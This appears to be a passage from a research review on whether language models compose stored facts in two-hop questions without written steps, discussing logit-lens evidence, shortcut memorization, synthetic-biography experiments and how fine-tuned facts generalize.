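The averages in *Hopping Too Late* do not establish the order of events within a single question, because the researchers could read the bridge in only 46 to 75% of correctly answered cases. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the answer often first becomes readable at the same layer as the bridge or an earlier one. This was more common in questions with more hops, and a few extreme cases did not account for it.

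A model that looked up the bridge and then used it should not behave this way. The model may instead go directly from the head entity toward the answer, as the one-layer network trained with identity examples does. Or the method used to read its states may miss bridges that the model does use. Ye and colleagues had trained a network whose upper layers used a bridge that the logit lens could no longer detect, so a bridge that is first readable in a late layer may have formed earlier. Patching could distinguish these explanations by changing the bridge and checking whether the early answer changes with it.

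Lin and colleagues also examined fine-tuned language models and report that correct two-hop answers consistently coincided with a link from the subject to the answer. They take this as a sign of widespread shortcut-like memorization. The finding is suggestive, but it can't by itself show which mechanism produced the answer, because a model that composes facts correctly will often come to associate the subject with the answer as well.

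A model may also contain both true two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits. According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers who traced the circuits of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found both. This would explain why different groups find evidence for each, and it casts doubt on any single account of how language models compose facts.

### Compositions in the pretraining text

Karmim and colleagues used invented biographies, which give more control than questions about real people. Their GPT-2 model could answer two-hop questions about a first group of people, who had appeared in compositions during pretraining, but not about a second group, who had appeared in none. A network modeled on Llama 3 gave nearly the same results. When pretraining included no compositions at all, enlarging the GPT-2 model from 124 million to 774 million weights left its two-hop accuracy on the second group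 at 1%.

The evidence of failure on the second group is solid, but the model's success on the first may not be composition. The researchers kept some people out of the fine-tuning questions, but they do not describe keeping any two-hop facts about those people out of pretraining. A pretraining sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" contains the answer to a test question. In the condition that adds such sentences in plain English, the added text comes to about 87 tokens for each of the 800,000 possible questions about the first group. Each sentence takes around a dozen tokens, so the model could have read every answer several times.

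Another of their measurements suggests that the model was not combining facts. In the condition with the highest accuracy, it answered 76% of the two-hop questions about the first group correctly, but only 60% of those for which it had answered both single questions correctly. If it were combining the two facts, knowing both should have helped. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text creates associations about particular people instead of a reusable ability to compose. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2%, which fits this suspicion, although a network trained only on two-hop text would probably fail on longer chains anyway.

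Fine-tuning could not make up for pretraining that contained no compositions. A restricted form of fine-tuning on two-hop questions raised accuracy to only 8% on the group the questions came from. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 99%, but the model then lost nearly all of its single facts about the other group.

### Newer models without written steps

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open models on the questions from *Hopping Too Late*, using the same kind of filter against shortcuts and scoring only questions for which the model knew both single facts. The newest models, from early 2025, included GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models were still less accurate when they answered directly than when they wrote out steps, though the gap may have been narrowing in larger models. Many scored zero in most question categories when they had to answer directly.

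These results cover only two hops, and an answer the model memorized earlier can still pass the filter. They also provide little evidence about the frontier models of 2026. Newer models are harder to test this way because many reason in writing before they answer. Balesni and colleagues left such models out because that reasoning can't always be switched off.

Training on invented facts does carry over to real questions when the model writes out its steps. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four models on generated puzzles and stories about fictional people. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The smallest model, with 600 million weights, improved its scores on real multi-step benchmarks by 56 to 131% relative to its starting scores. Training on worked solutions to the same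 problems did not transfer. But the prompts contained all the relevant facts, so the experiment tests how models combine facts in text rather than facts they have stored.

### Scale and variety of the training data

At φ = 7.2, the standard network needed about 1,100 passes through its training data to compose ID facts reliably. Training for 300,000 steps on the comparison data in *Grokking in the Wild* amounts to about 17,000 passes. Karmim and colleagues trained on 39.3 billion tokens, or about 650 passes through their basic set of biographies. That is roughly 16 times as many tokens as a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of that size. By contrast, nobody trains a large commercial model on its whole corpus hundreds of times.

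The comparison is not quite fair to large models, because a big corpus states a well-known fact many times in different documents. The difficulty is more likely to affect rare facts, which may occur in only a few documents and never as the second step of an inference. The errors on real comparison questions were of this kind, and most involved lakes, rivers and airports, for which the added data contained too few inferred facts.

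The experiment with larger GPT-2 models shows that adding weights does not solve this problem. It is less clear whether more varied training text could. Karmim and colleagues point out that long documents often mention related facts together, which might substitute for explicit compositions, but they could not test this with their synthetic biographies.

### Names that span several tokens

Real names usually take several tokens, and many people share a first name. In the standard world, two-token names slowed generalization down without preventing it. In the English biographies, with the mix of formats that gave the best two-hop accuracy, the model still recalled about 95% of majors and employers, but its recall of a person's friend or enemy fell from about 86% to 60%. A major comes from a short list, while a friend is one of 100,000 people. Karmim and colleagues think that when compositions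 take up space in the training batches, the ability to retrieve a particular name declines first.

A two-hop question about a friend's birthday depends on that ability, so some apparent failures to compose may be failures to find the right person. This can't explain the failure on the invented couples, because Balesni and colleagues chose names that are single tokens in Llama 3.

Long names also complicate the measurements, because the logit lens ranks single tokens and can show at most how a name begins. Biran and colleagues used a method that lets the model write out a full description, and so found bridge entities in early layers where they were not yet among the top tokens. Studies of pretrained models that rely on the logit lens may therefore place the first hop in too late a layer.

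### Facts seen in many contexts

A synthetic atomic fact has one form, which the network can use as soon as it has learned the fact, but a model can memorize a fact from text without being able to answer questions about it. In a companion study to their work on comparisons, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies without rewording them. The models reproduced the biographies with more than 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, yet after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer almost none about the other half. More exposure did not help, even when each person appeared 1,350 times, but training on several differently worded versions of each biography did.

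A language model can memorize a fact and still be unable to answer a direct question about it, let alone use it in a longer chain. Karmim et al. and Balesni et al. both reworded their facts for this reason. Their models then recalled the facts reliably but did not compose them, so varied wording and use as a second hop appear to be separate requirements.

Pretraining may meet both conditions for well-known facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) argue that pretraining builds "extractive structures", which let a model draw conclusions from facts it learns later in fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues, who adapted that study's design for their experiment with natural facts, say the study was well controlled but used only one type of entity, such as cities linked to people, so its results may not support the idea in general.

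*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines which known facts support such conclusions. The researchers taught a model arbitrary new pairings, such as Paris with "crab", and tested whether it gave the same answer for Munich. The model extended new pairings more readily when a simple linear formula could read the underlying facts from its hidden states before fine-tuning. This predicted generalization better than recall did, even after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject occurs. The paper calls facts that a model can recite but not build on "inert". It tests statistical guesses, not two-hop lookups, so the result does not show that linearly readable facts also work as second hops.
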